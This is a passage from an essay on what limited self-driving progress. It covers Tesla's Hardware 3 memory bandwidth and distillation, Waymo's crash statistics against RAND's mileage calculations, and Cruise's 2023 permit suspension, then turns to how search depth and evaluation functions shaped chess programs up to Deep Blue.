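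More arithmetic speed would not help. A single Hardware 3 chip can do 72 trillion operations per second, so at 28 GB/s it must perform about 2,600 operations on every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. At the intended 68 GB/s, it would need about 1,060. Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* likewise says of the April admission that the obstacle was memory bandwidth more than processing power.

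This may also explain why Tesla praised the chip in 2019 and gave up on it in 2026. Convolutional networks reuse each weight many times per image, so they do a lot of arithmetic per byte, and a slow memory connection would hardly have affected them. If the newer driving networks have many more weights and use each one less often, the same connection would slow them far more. Whoever chose the chip would then have estimated the number of operations correctly but still been wrong about whether the chip was adequate, because the kind of network changed.

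Even without the flaw, Hardware 3 might not have been sufficient. It could have run a network about 2.4 times as large as it can now, but AI4 could have run a network more than three times that size.

### The backup chip

CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s New HW3 Self-Driving Computer* (2019) explains that Hardware 3 has two chips so that they can check each other's results and provide a backup, not to double the speed. This redundancy is relevant to the difference between supervised and driverless operation. Tesla advertised "full redundancy at optimal cost" when it presented the chip to engineers. As the software grew, however, Tesla began to use both chips to run a single copy of it.

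That is acceptable with a driver at the wheel, because the driver is the backup. In a driverless car, one chip has to be able to take over if the other fails, so the same software can need up to twice as much hardware. According to Electrek, this made Tesla's promise "virtually impossible" to keep on Hardware 3. That is slightly too strong, since the backup might only need to run a small network that brings the car to a safe stop. But a computer that runs a car well under supervision may still not be good enough for driverless operation.

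### Distilling version 14 for older cars

After Tesla gave up on driverless operation for Hardware 3, it offered owners of those cars a reduced version of its newest software. Musk said in April that this "distilled" form of FSD version 14, usually called v14 Lite, would arrive by the end of June. Schock described it in December as the alternative left to those owners, and it still requires supervision.

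*Distillation* is a way of making a small network behave like a large one:

1. Engineers train a large network, the teacher, without worrying about whether it will fit in the car.
2. They run the teacher on many recordings and save its outputs.
3. They train a much smaller network, the student, to produce the same outputs.
4. They install only the student.

A student usually learns more this way than from the original recordings. A recording shows only that the human driver slowed down. The teacher's output might give slowing down a probability of 70 percent, changing lanes 25 percent and carrying on 5 percent, which shows how close the decision was. Engineers can also produce as many examples as they like by running the teacher on more recordings.

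Distillation uses training compute in a data centre to save on-board compute in the car. If version 14 used all of AI4's bandwidth, the student on Hardware 3 could read only an eighth as many bytes per frame at the same frame rate. A reduction of that size is likely to remove some ability. Since a student learns mainly from common situations, the losses may well be concentrated in rare ones, which a driverless car has to handle without a supervising driver to step in.

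The result is close to a swap experiment, with 2025 software running on a 2019 computer. The computer drives far better with v14 Lite than with anything Tesla could have installed when the computer was new, which is evidence that algorithms and training are important. Tesla could not have shipped v14 Lite in 2019, because it had no version 14 to distil. The experiment would be more informative with a measurement, such as how often drivers have to intervene with each version on the same roads.

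Tesla's software has also lagged behind its hardware. When AI4 cars first went on sale in 2023, they ran software written for Hardware 3 and shrank the images from their better cameras to match. Tesla didn't release a version that used the full resolution until December 2024, so for nearly two years owners got little benefit from much better hardware.

### Tesla's claim that AI4 is enough

Tesla now makes the same claim for AI4 that it once made for Hardware 3. Musk said in April 2026 that AI4 could drive much more safely than a human, and that AI5 would therefore go into robots and data centres instead of cars. Tesla also has an interest in this claim, because AI5 is more than a year late and customers who believed they needed it might wait for it before buying a car.

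On the same call, Musk announced an improved AI4 for 2027 with twice the memory and about 10 percent more speed and bandwidth. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI4's memory is already getting tight. Musk's reason was that Tesla would eventually be the only company still buying the old memory chips. His explanation is plausible, since a company worried about bandwidth would probably want more than a 10 percent increase. It is less convincing for the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which reportedly has an updated AI4 computer with more memory. Tesla may have wanted the extra memory for cars it intends to run without a driver.

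Tesla's driverless taxis, which now carry passengers, are far better evidence for AI4. 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese report on the December shareholder meeting, says that the service operates in eight cities in Texas and Florida and has covered 10 million miles (16 million kilometres) without a driver. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. More than 1,000 Cybercabs are in Texas, and the rest of the fleet is made up of Model Y cars, which customers can buy with AI4.

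According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the mileage and injury figures are Tesla's own and nobody has audited them. The record is also very recent. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, reports that the taxis had driven only about 2 million miles by the end of September, so they covered about four-fifths of the total in the following nine weeks or so. That is growth of about 20 percent a week, in line with the double-digit weekly growth Tesla reported in October. Waymo has been running driverless taxis for much longer and has a far larger record for judging safety.

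The taxis show that AI4 can drive without supervision in the areas where Tesla has chosen to offer them. Nobody has shown this for Hardware 3. The taxis don't settle the claim for customers' cars, which people will want to use on every road and in any weather. Tesla's staff also move taxis remotely when they get stuck, and Musk said in December that the software to let private owners do this wasn't finished.

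### Customers' cars and the dates that slipped

About 1.74 million people subscribed to the supervised version of FSD at the end of September 2026, two-thirds more than a year earlier. Version 15, which began to reach cars in North America on 21 November, is 25 times better than its predecessor in critical safety situations, according to Tesla. If that is roughly right, new software has greatly improved the system on the same computer. Drivers still have to watch the road, but Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors in October that unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027.

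That date is the latest of many. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) lists most of the earlier ones, and Fortune (2025) reported the promise for Austin when Musk made it.

| What Musk promised | For when | Newest Tesla computer at that date |
|---|---|---|
| A drive across the United States without human control | 2017 | Hardware 2 |
| Full autonomy | 2018 | Hardware 2 |
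| A million driverless taxis | 2020 | Hardware 3 |
| Unsupervised driving in Austin | June 2025 | AI4 |
| Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Late 2026 | AI4 |

AI4 had been on sale for almost two and a half years by June 2025, and by Tesla's own account it was powerful enough throughout that time. The dates kept slipping anyway, so if that account is right, something other than on-board compute must have been missing.

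### What was missing besides on-board compute

Musk has named several other obstacles himself. In January 2026 he said that Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of driving data before unsupervised driving would be safe. This claim also suited the company, because no competitor had nearly as many customers' cars collecting data. Tesla's fleet was approaching 10 billion miles with FSD in April. By December it had passed 29.5 billion kilometres, or about 18 billion miles, but customers' cars had not become driverless.

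So 10 billion miles of data may have been necessary but weren't sufficient. Adding training miles soon brings diminishing returns if the network stays the same size, as NVIDIA's researchers found with Alpamayo-R1. On-board compute limits the size of the network, so a car with a weak computer also benefits less from the data a large fleet collects. Supervised miles are less useful for validation than their number suggests, because they don't show what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Each new software version also makes the earlier miles less relevant.

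In April Musk gave software as the main reason for waiting, saying it made no sense to release unsupervised driving widely while Tesla knew of "major architectural improvements" that would make it safer. Electrek objected that software can always be improved, so by this standard the release would never come. But Musk was referring to a complete redesign, and waiting several months for that is reasonable if it really does reduce crashes. The redesign, version 15, arrived in November, so unfinished software will be a less convincing explanation if unsupervised driving slips again after the second quarter of 2027.

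Musk expects to release unsupervised driving one area at a time, as Tesla confirms that each is safe, and he mentioned difficult junctions, poor road markings and bad weather. A car may therefore be allowed to drive itself inside an approved area but need a human outside it, even though its computer is the same in both places. Some of the harder areas may need a larger network than AI4 can run. Until Tesla has tried, nobody can tell whether those areas need only more testing or a better computer.

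The Cybercab also faces a regulatory obstacle that a better processor would not have reduced. The US road safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company had certified that the car meets federal standards, and gave it until 30 October to answer.

Training compute may also have been a constraint. Tesla expects to have 400 megawatts of it by the end of 2026, for its cars and robots together. Tesla would have little reason to build so much if it thought its training runs were already large enough, though the robots could account for a good part of it.

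The evidence that on-board compute was the binding constraint is strong for particular cars. In 2018 Tesla had networks it couldn't install, and in 2026 it has software that drives taxis on AI4 but that it can't fit into Hardware 3 without shrinking it. Owners of the 4 million Hardware 3 cars would be better off today if Tesla had given them more memory bandwidth in 2019, but they would still have to supervise their cars, as owners of AI4 cars do. They couldn't have had driverless cars several years earlier without the software of 2026, which Tesla would still have had to spend those years developing and validating.

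## Waymo and the miles needed to show that a car is safe

Waymo has had far more freedom than Tesla in choosing its on-board computers. It owns its taxis, so it can install large computers and replace them when a better network needs more computing power. A powerful computer shortens an electric car's range, which might put off a private owner, but a taxi company can recharge more often. Even so, ten years passed between the project's first impressive drives and its first driverless service for the public.

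### From ten difficult routes to 14 cities

Google started the project in 2009. The company's founders picked ten difficult routes in California, each 100 miles (160 kilometres) long, and asked the team to complete every one without a human taking over. They finished in 2010. The team could retry a route after a failure, so the result showed that the car could drive 1,000 hard miles, but not how reliably.

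In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small Google car without a steering wheel or pedals. Five years later the project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona. Growth was slow at first, and Waymo did not pass a million miles with nobody at the wheel until January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles*.

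After that the service grew quickly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from state data that California alone had about 357,000 a week by September 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities with the service. Waymo says little about the size of its fleet, but Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg estimates that add up to at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco.

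### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a test has to detect a very rare event.

Suppose a car has the same small probability F of causing a death in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers could get through a short test by luck, so the test has to be long enough that such a car would pass only 5 percent of the time:

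(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

With F = 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles (440 million kilometres). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google had 55 cars at the time, and they had driven 1.3 million miles by themselves in six years.

That case requires the fewest miles, because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a fleet with one death needs about 435 million miles to reach the same confidence, and a fleet with two needs about 580 million.

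It takes much longer to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the car's, the distance required is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Using 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5 percent, and adding 0.842 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20 percent safer, the test requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the fleet of 100. Without the 0.842 it would require 5 billion, but it would miss the improvement half the time. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, small improvements take far more miles to prove. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion.

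*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The inaccuracy matters little for a car 20 percent safer than human drivers, which would have about 100 deaths in the 11 billion miles needed to show the improvement, but it matters more for a much safer car. By an exact calculation, a car with a fifth of the human death rate would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of proving that it is safer at all. That is about a twentieth of the distance needed for the 20 percent improvement, so the RAND figures are discouraging mainly for cars that are only a little better than human drivers.

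### Why commoner crashes give an answer sooner

The required distance is inversely proportional to how often an event happens. Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculation for injuries and for crashes of any kind:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to show the car is no worse | Miles to show a 20 percent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
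| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A company can therefore learn within a few years whether its cars injure fewer people, but it then has to assume that deaths follow the same pattern. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, because a car might avoid many small collisions at junctions and still have a rare fault that kills people at high speed.

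The calculation also assumes that every mile is alike and that the car doesn't change, though strictly speaking the mile count should restart with each new software version. Supervised miles, such as Tesla's, are weaker evidence, and a company that drives without supervision is already exposing the public to the risk it wants to measure.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before release, and recommended simulations, tests of particular situations and small pilot services. Ladkin (2025) complains in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions more than twenty years earlier. Waymo followed much the same course. By early 2023 it had driven tens of millions of miles on public roads, nearly all with a person at the wheel, and tens of billions in simulation. Before each release, it also prepares a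 safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation makes it easy to add miles, but it can reveal failures only in situations that the simulator reproduces well enough.

Waiting for proof of safety can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a later RAND study, compares releasing self-driving cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Earlier release usually saves lives in such models, because human drivers keep causing fatal crashes in the meantime.

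### Waymo's safety record through June 2026

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers as follows:

1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that every operator must file with the US road safety regulator, whoever was at fault.
2. It takes human crashes from police records in the same counties, and leaves out freeways.
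3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since people crash more often in dense areas.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because about 32 percent of them never reach the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
5. It divides the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven.

The last step is needed because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a taxi fleet's crash rate with the 1.9 figure would make the taxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are. The RAND threshold has a similar problem, since it counts each death once however many vehicles were in the crash.

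| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% | 55 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% | 357 |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% | 841 |

The first row means that Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have been in about 58. Luck can't plausibly explain so large a difference, even with a count as small as 3. The upper end of the usual 95 percent range is about 9 crashes, which would still be an 85 percent reduction. The count could rise a little, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this row until it has the police report.

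The largest improvement was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169. Waymo can do less to prevent these because other drivers cause most of them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that in the more severe rear-end crashes of driverless cars from all operators, the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle.

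Earlier results were similar. A peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles (about 4, compared with an expected 20 for human drivers). A second, after 56.7 million miles, found 85 percent fewer serious injuries. Insurance claims are better evidence of who was to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims against Waymo were 92 percent below those against human drivers. They were also 90 percent below those against people driving the newest cars, a harder comparison than the average driver.

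### Objections to the comparison

Quartz lists three criticisms: the taxis drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped, severe crashes are too rare to count reliably, and most of the analysis comes from Waymo or its partners.

The first objection is correct, but it limits where the result applies more than it weakens the result. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same areas, so easy streets help both. But the comparison doesn't measure safety on freeways or in snow, which hardly falls in any of the five areas.

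Deaths are so rare that Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare them separately. It also can no longer use the simplest RAND test, which requires a record of no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. Waymo could hardly have prevented the death, but a count that ignores fault has to include it. With one death, the threshold is 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach in 2027 at its recent rate of about 50 million miles per quarter.

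An independent study partly answers the third criticism. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, examined nearly 50 million Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer of them per mile than human drivers. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The institute still depended on crash reports that operators write and on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that no other major operator releases its driverless mileage, so nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors.

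The reports can be incomplete. Jang found that in at least 46 percent of the crashes for which an operator's form named a police agency, the written description didn't mention the police. A researcher who uses the descriptions to decide which crashes are serious enough to count will miss some.

The evidence is weakest for San Francisco. The institute found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, compared with 76 percent fewer in Phoenix, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent rules about which crashes are reportable may explain the difference. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies measure different things, but the gap matters because Waymo's human benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the benchmark for Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but more than half of the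 injury crashes it expected from human drivers over its total mileage. If the true San Francisco benchmark were half as high, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 75 percent.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. Hubbard reports that 48 percent of Waymo's miles in California had no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often the more severe crashes cause an injury. But they don't account for all of Waymo's lower crash rate. Even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and every injury crash happened in the other half, the rate with passengers would be 1.34 per million miles, 64 percent below the human rate. The figures for airbags, which open whether or not anyone is inside, also show an 82 percent reduction.

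There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate. The exact percentage reduction is less certain, and the effect on deaths is probably large but unproven.

### Failures that the crash statistics missed

Cars with a low crash rate can still have faults that engineers haven't found. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. The company corrected the software in its first recall.

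The second collision is more instructive because every car in a fleet runs the same software and may make the same mistake, while two human drivers who meet the same strange vehicle will probably react differently. The RAND formula treats each mile as a separate trial, so it underestimates the risk of a fault that the whole fleet shares.

Later recalls also concerned unusual objects and situations. In 2025 Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That year its taxis also repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children in Austin and Atlanta. Austin's school district recorded about 20 cases, and federal investigators looked into the problem. Cameras on the buses revealed the dangerous behaviour, which doesn't appear in injury counts because nobody was hurt. Early in 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica,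 California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour, and the child reported minor injuries.

Waymo kept expanding despite what CBT News calls a string of recalls, but it halted freeway rides for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them at the end of July.

### The march of nines

Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving software for five years, attributed the long wait to a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third. Each nine cuts failures tenfold, and in Karpathy's experience each takes about as much work as the one before.

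If every step takes T years, the time needed to reduce a failure rate from f₀ to f₁ is

T × log₁₀(f₀ / f₁)

Suppose Google's car had a serious failure every 100 miles in 2010, and a driverless taxi can have no more than one every million miles. The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of 10,000, or four nines. Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, which makes T between 1.7 and 2.5 years per nine. At that rate, four nines would take 7 to 10 years, ending between 2017 and 2020. The match with Waymo's launch is encouraging, but it depends on an invented starting point and on another company's rate of progress, which Karpathy himself wasn't sure of.

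The rule explains why demonstrations mislead people. Karpathy recalled that a faultless ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014 made him think the technology was very close. A car that fails every 10,000 miles will complete 999 out of 1,000 ten-mile rides without trouble. After a few good drives, neither a passenger nor an executive setting a release date can distinguish it from a car that is a hundred times safer, as Tesla's timetable suggests.

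Combining the rule with the RAND formula shows that validation is a small part of the work until a car is already good, when it begins to dominate. Each nine takes the same amount of engineering as the last, but ten times as many miles to prove. Showing that a car fails less than once in 10,000 miles takes 30,000 miles without a failure, which a small fleet can drive in weeks. Showing that it fails less than once in a million miles takes 3 million, more than twice what Google's cars drove between 2009 and 2015. For once in 100 million miles, it takes 300 million.

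Waymo also made the problem easier by letting the car stop and get advice from a remote worker when it is unsure. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or one about every 200 miles (330 kilometres). A supervised car that needed help this often would be nowhere near driverless, because the person supervising it might have only a second to react. A car that detects its own uncertainty and can wait safely can be far less reliable at everything else. After the drive to Odense, Dickmanns had wanted his next system to have this ability to detect its own errors.

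Waymo's remote workers give advice and don't supervise each car continuously, so the taxis are driverless in the sense that matters for safety, though critics argue that Waymo has only moved the human out of sight. The workers do add to the cost of every mile.

### How Cruise lost its permission to drive

A driverless service also needs permission to operate, and a company can lose it suddenly. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was Waymo's main rival in 2023. It had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 more in Texas and Arizona, and investors had valued it at $30 billion.

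On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits. The state's motor vehicle department said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this but stopped driverless operation nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors ended the taxi programme in December 2024.

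Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles. Human drivers would have had about one serious-injury crash over that distance, at Waymo's benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles. The crash therefore showed almost nothing about whether Cruise was more dangerous than human drivers. But after running someone over, the car pulled to the side of the road with the person still underneath, a kind of failure that no attentive human would commit.

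Cruise's handling of the crash probably did the company more damage than the crash itself. Regulators can't check a company's safety by counting deaths, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. Once California stopped trusting Cruise's account, Cruise's other safety evidence became much less convincing. General Motors was also losing billions of dollars on Cruise, and attributed its decision to the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market. With a more patient owner, Cruise might have recovered.

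The case complicates the argument for early release. Cars that are slightly safer than people will still have terrible crashes, and if one crash shuts down a programme, releasing the cars early may not save lives.

### How much of the delay was validation

Google's own tests show that its cars weren't ready in the middle of the decade. Google reported to California that they drove about 424,000 miles on public roads between September 2014 and November 2015. Engineers replayed the moments when the test driver had taken over, and concluded that in 13 of them the car would otherwise have hit something. That is about one contact every 33,000 miles, several times as often as human drivers crash, even allowing for crashes that people don't report. Some of the 13 would have been trivial, but even a perfect measurement of the cars' safety in 2015 would have shown that they still needed test drivers.

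Waymo opened its service to the public in 2020 without waiting for strict validation. It relied on supervised driving, simulation and engineering judgement, and launched in an area with wide streets and good weather. It took more than two years after the launch to reach a million miles without a driver, and the first clear statistical evidence of fewer injuries used data up to October 2023.

By 2020 the car could already drive alone, but Waymo added places and vehicles slowly until 2023. That year California also allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and rides grew 25-fold in the next two years. The earlier growth was probably slow partly because Waymo had to validate the car's safety and get permission to operate, but the pandemic, the cost of the cars and the work of adapting the software to San Francisco must also have contributed.

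The system is also still improving. Hubbard reports that collisions in California, including the slightest contacts, fell from 291 in the second quarter of 2026 to 201 in the third, even though the cars drove 18 percent farther.

Waymo probably spent most of the ten years between the 1,000 miles and the public launch improving the car, and much of the following three on validation and getting permission. The division can't be exact, because test drives that measure the car's safety also reveal faults to fix.

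A lack of computing power may still have slowed the improvement. Learned vision became practical only after 2012, and Waymo's scaling study suggests that more training compute would still help. But there is little sign that on-board compute held Waymo back once suitable processors existed. Waymo could buy the computer it needed and had to wait only for better software, whereas Tesla's owners had to wait for both.

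## Chess and Go

The effect of faster processors is easier to isolate in board games than in driving, which also depends on sensors, maps, test miles and permits. Board games have exact rules and a common scale of playing strength, and a program can play thousands of test games without endangering anyone. Most AI research remained on 1 MIPS machines until 1990. Chess was the main exception, because its prestige led computer companies to lend out their fastest machines. Moravec traces the rise of chess programs from a beginner's rating in 1956 to a champion's in 1997. He credits a few good ideas and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore.

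### How a chess program searches

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead:

1. It generates every legal move, every reply to each move, every answer to each reply, and so on to a chosen depth.
2. It gives each final position a score, mainly by adding up the pieces and adjusting for things like the safety of the king. The formula for this is the *evaluation function*.
3. It works backwards from these scores. Where it is the program's turn, a position is worth as much as the best position that can follow. Where it is the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the worst.
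4. It plays the move with the highest value.

A typical chess position has about 38 legal moves, so each extra *ply* (a move by one player) multiplies the work by 38. Looking four ply ahead requires examining about 2 million positions, and six ply about 3 billion.

Programs can skip most of these positions. If a move lets the opponent capture the queen for nothing, the program can reject it without looking at the opponent's other 37 replies. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that this shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, cuts the multiplier to about six. Six is roughly the square root of 38, so the same computer can look about twice as far ahead.

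Another early improvement, *quiescence search*, continues along captures until the position is quiet. Without it, a program that stops searching just after it captures a knight may not notice that it is about to lose a rook. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reports that quiescence search usually requires searching two to four times as many positions but strengthens a program as much as four extra ply, which could require a thousand times as many. So even in chess, the classic case for hardware, this one idea improved play as much as a computer several hundred times faster might have.

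### How much strength a faster computer adds

The Elo scale converts the results of games into ratings. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the points, where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 200 points means a score of 76 percent, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1500, a master 2200, and Garry Kasparov, the world champion from 1985 to 2000, had about 2850 at his peak.

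In the 1970s programmers noticed that each additional ply (one move by one player) that a chess program searched added about 200 rating points. Since each ply takes six times as much searching, a computer ten times as fast should be about 260 points stronger. One of the designers of Belle, a chess machine at Bell Laboratories, tested this relationship by playing the machine against copies of itself that searched one ply deeper. Belle at three ply scored 4 out of 20 against Belle at four ply, a difference of about 240 rating points. The two versions differed only in search depth, so this is good evidence that speed itself adds strength. But the gains shrank once the machine's rating passed about 2000.

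*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found a similar figure in records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 percent of the variation in strength. The paper attributes the remaining 12 percent to other factors, including better algorithms.

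That split overstates hardware's contribution. Programs with faster computers were usually also newer, so the calculation credits hardware with software improvements made at the same time. For example, *Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, describes a jump in the top rating on a Swedish list in 2008. The rating rose by four years' worth of normal progress just as the testers moved to a faster computer and a much better program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers have shown by experiment that computing power improves performance. Belle supports that claim but doesn't show how much of the improvement since 1957 came from hardware.

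### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3.5 points to 2.5. It combined a 30-processor supercomputer with 480 chips that Feng-hsiung Hsu had designed solely for chess. It searched an average of 126 million positions per second during the match (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). In three minutes it could look about 12 ply ahead along every line that alpha-beta pruning left open, and it followed the most forcing lines to about 40 ply.

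Hsu estimates that an ordinary computer needs up to 40,000 instructions to process one position as thoroughly as his chips did. Deep Blue was therefore doing the work of a general-purpose computer of up to 5 million MIPS, which is tens of thousands of times as fast as a PC of 1997. (Moravec put it at about 3 percent of his figure for the human brain.)

But speed was only part of the reason for the victory. An earlier version of Deep Blue, which had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions per second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. The match was tied after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone apparently "didn't suffice". The team decided that Deep Blue already searched well enough and spent most of the following year on its evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000.

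Deep Blue scored 2 points out of 6 against Garry Kasparov in 1996 and 3.5 out of 6 in 1997, an improvement of about 180 rating points. If each extra ply of search is worth 200 points, its extra speed should have added about 60, and at most about 100. Six games are too few for a reliable rating, but the difference suggests that the team's work on chess knowledge mattered at least as much as the extra chips.

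### Forecasts of a computer champion

People had been predicting a computer champion for forty years:

| Forecast | Basis | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | Early AI programs | Within 10 years | 30 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1980s | Speed of chess machines | 1998 | 1 year too late |
| Jim Adams, about 1990 | Not reported | Within 4 years | About 3 years too early |
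| Hsu and colleagues, 1990 | Speed of chess machines, plus planned improvements | "Perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years too early |

Simon, one of the founders of AI, made the least successful forecast. Ten years later, when his forecast came due, the best program had just reached the level of an average tournament player. In *The Machine Age*, Norvig (2011) compares the forecast with the race to the Moon. Adams, of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave his predicted date to Compute! (1990) soon after Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor.

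Sceptics' predictions were no more accurate. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts in 1984 couldn't agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. In January 1988 Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, but Deep Thought did so ten months later.

Kurzweil's chess forecast is the most persuasive example of extrapolating AI capability from hardware speed. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he describes estimating how many moves ahead a champion-level program would have to look, and then when special-purpose machines would be fast enough to do it. However, he was describing a forecast that had already come true, and people are more likely to retell those than the ones that failed.

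The forecast by Hsu and colleagues is more informative because they published the calculation in advance. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second and had a rating of about 2600. A machine examining a billion positions per second would be over 1,000 times as fast, so it could search nearly four ply deeper. They predicted that it would reach a rating of 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's best on the same scale.

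Deep Blue, the machine they eventually built, had about an eighth of that speed. Their formula would still have put the 1997 version some 270 rating points above Kasparov, enough to score about 5 out of 6, but it scored 3.5. The formula would have put the 1996 version far enough ahead to score more than 4, but it scored 2. The extrapolation therefore came close to the right date partly because two errors offset each other over such a short period. The formula overestimated how much speed was worth at the top level, but it also didn't account for the strength the team gained from a better evaluation function.

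The five-year delay was due more to a shortage of design time and money for hardware than to a wait for the chip industry to advance. Hsu's team spent three years designing the first Deep Blue chip and received it in September 1995. Even the 1997 chips used a manufacturing process that was no longer the most advanced. Hsu also notes that IBM had built at least one supercomputer of the same type with over 4,000 processors, enough for a chess machine more than 100 times as fast as Deep Blue for anyone willing to pay.

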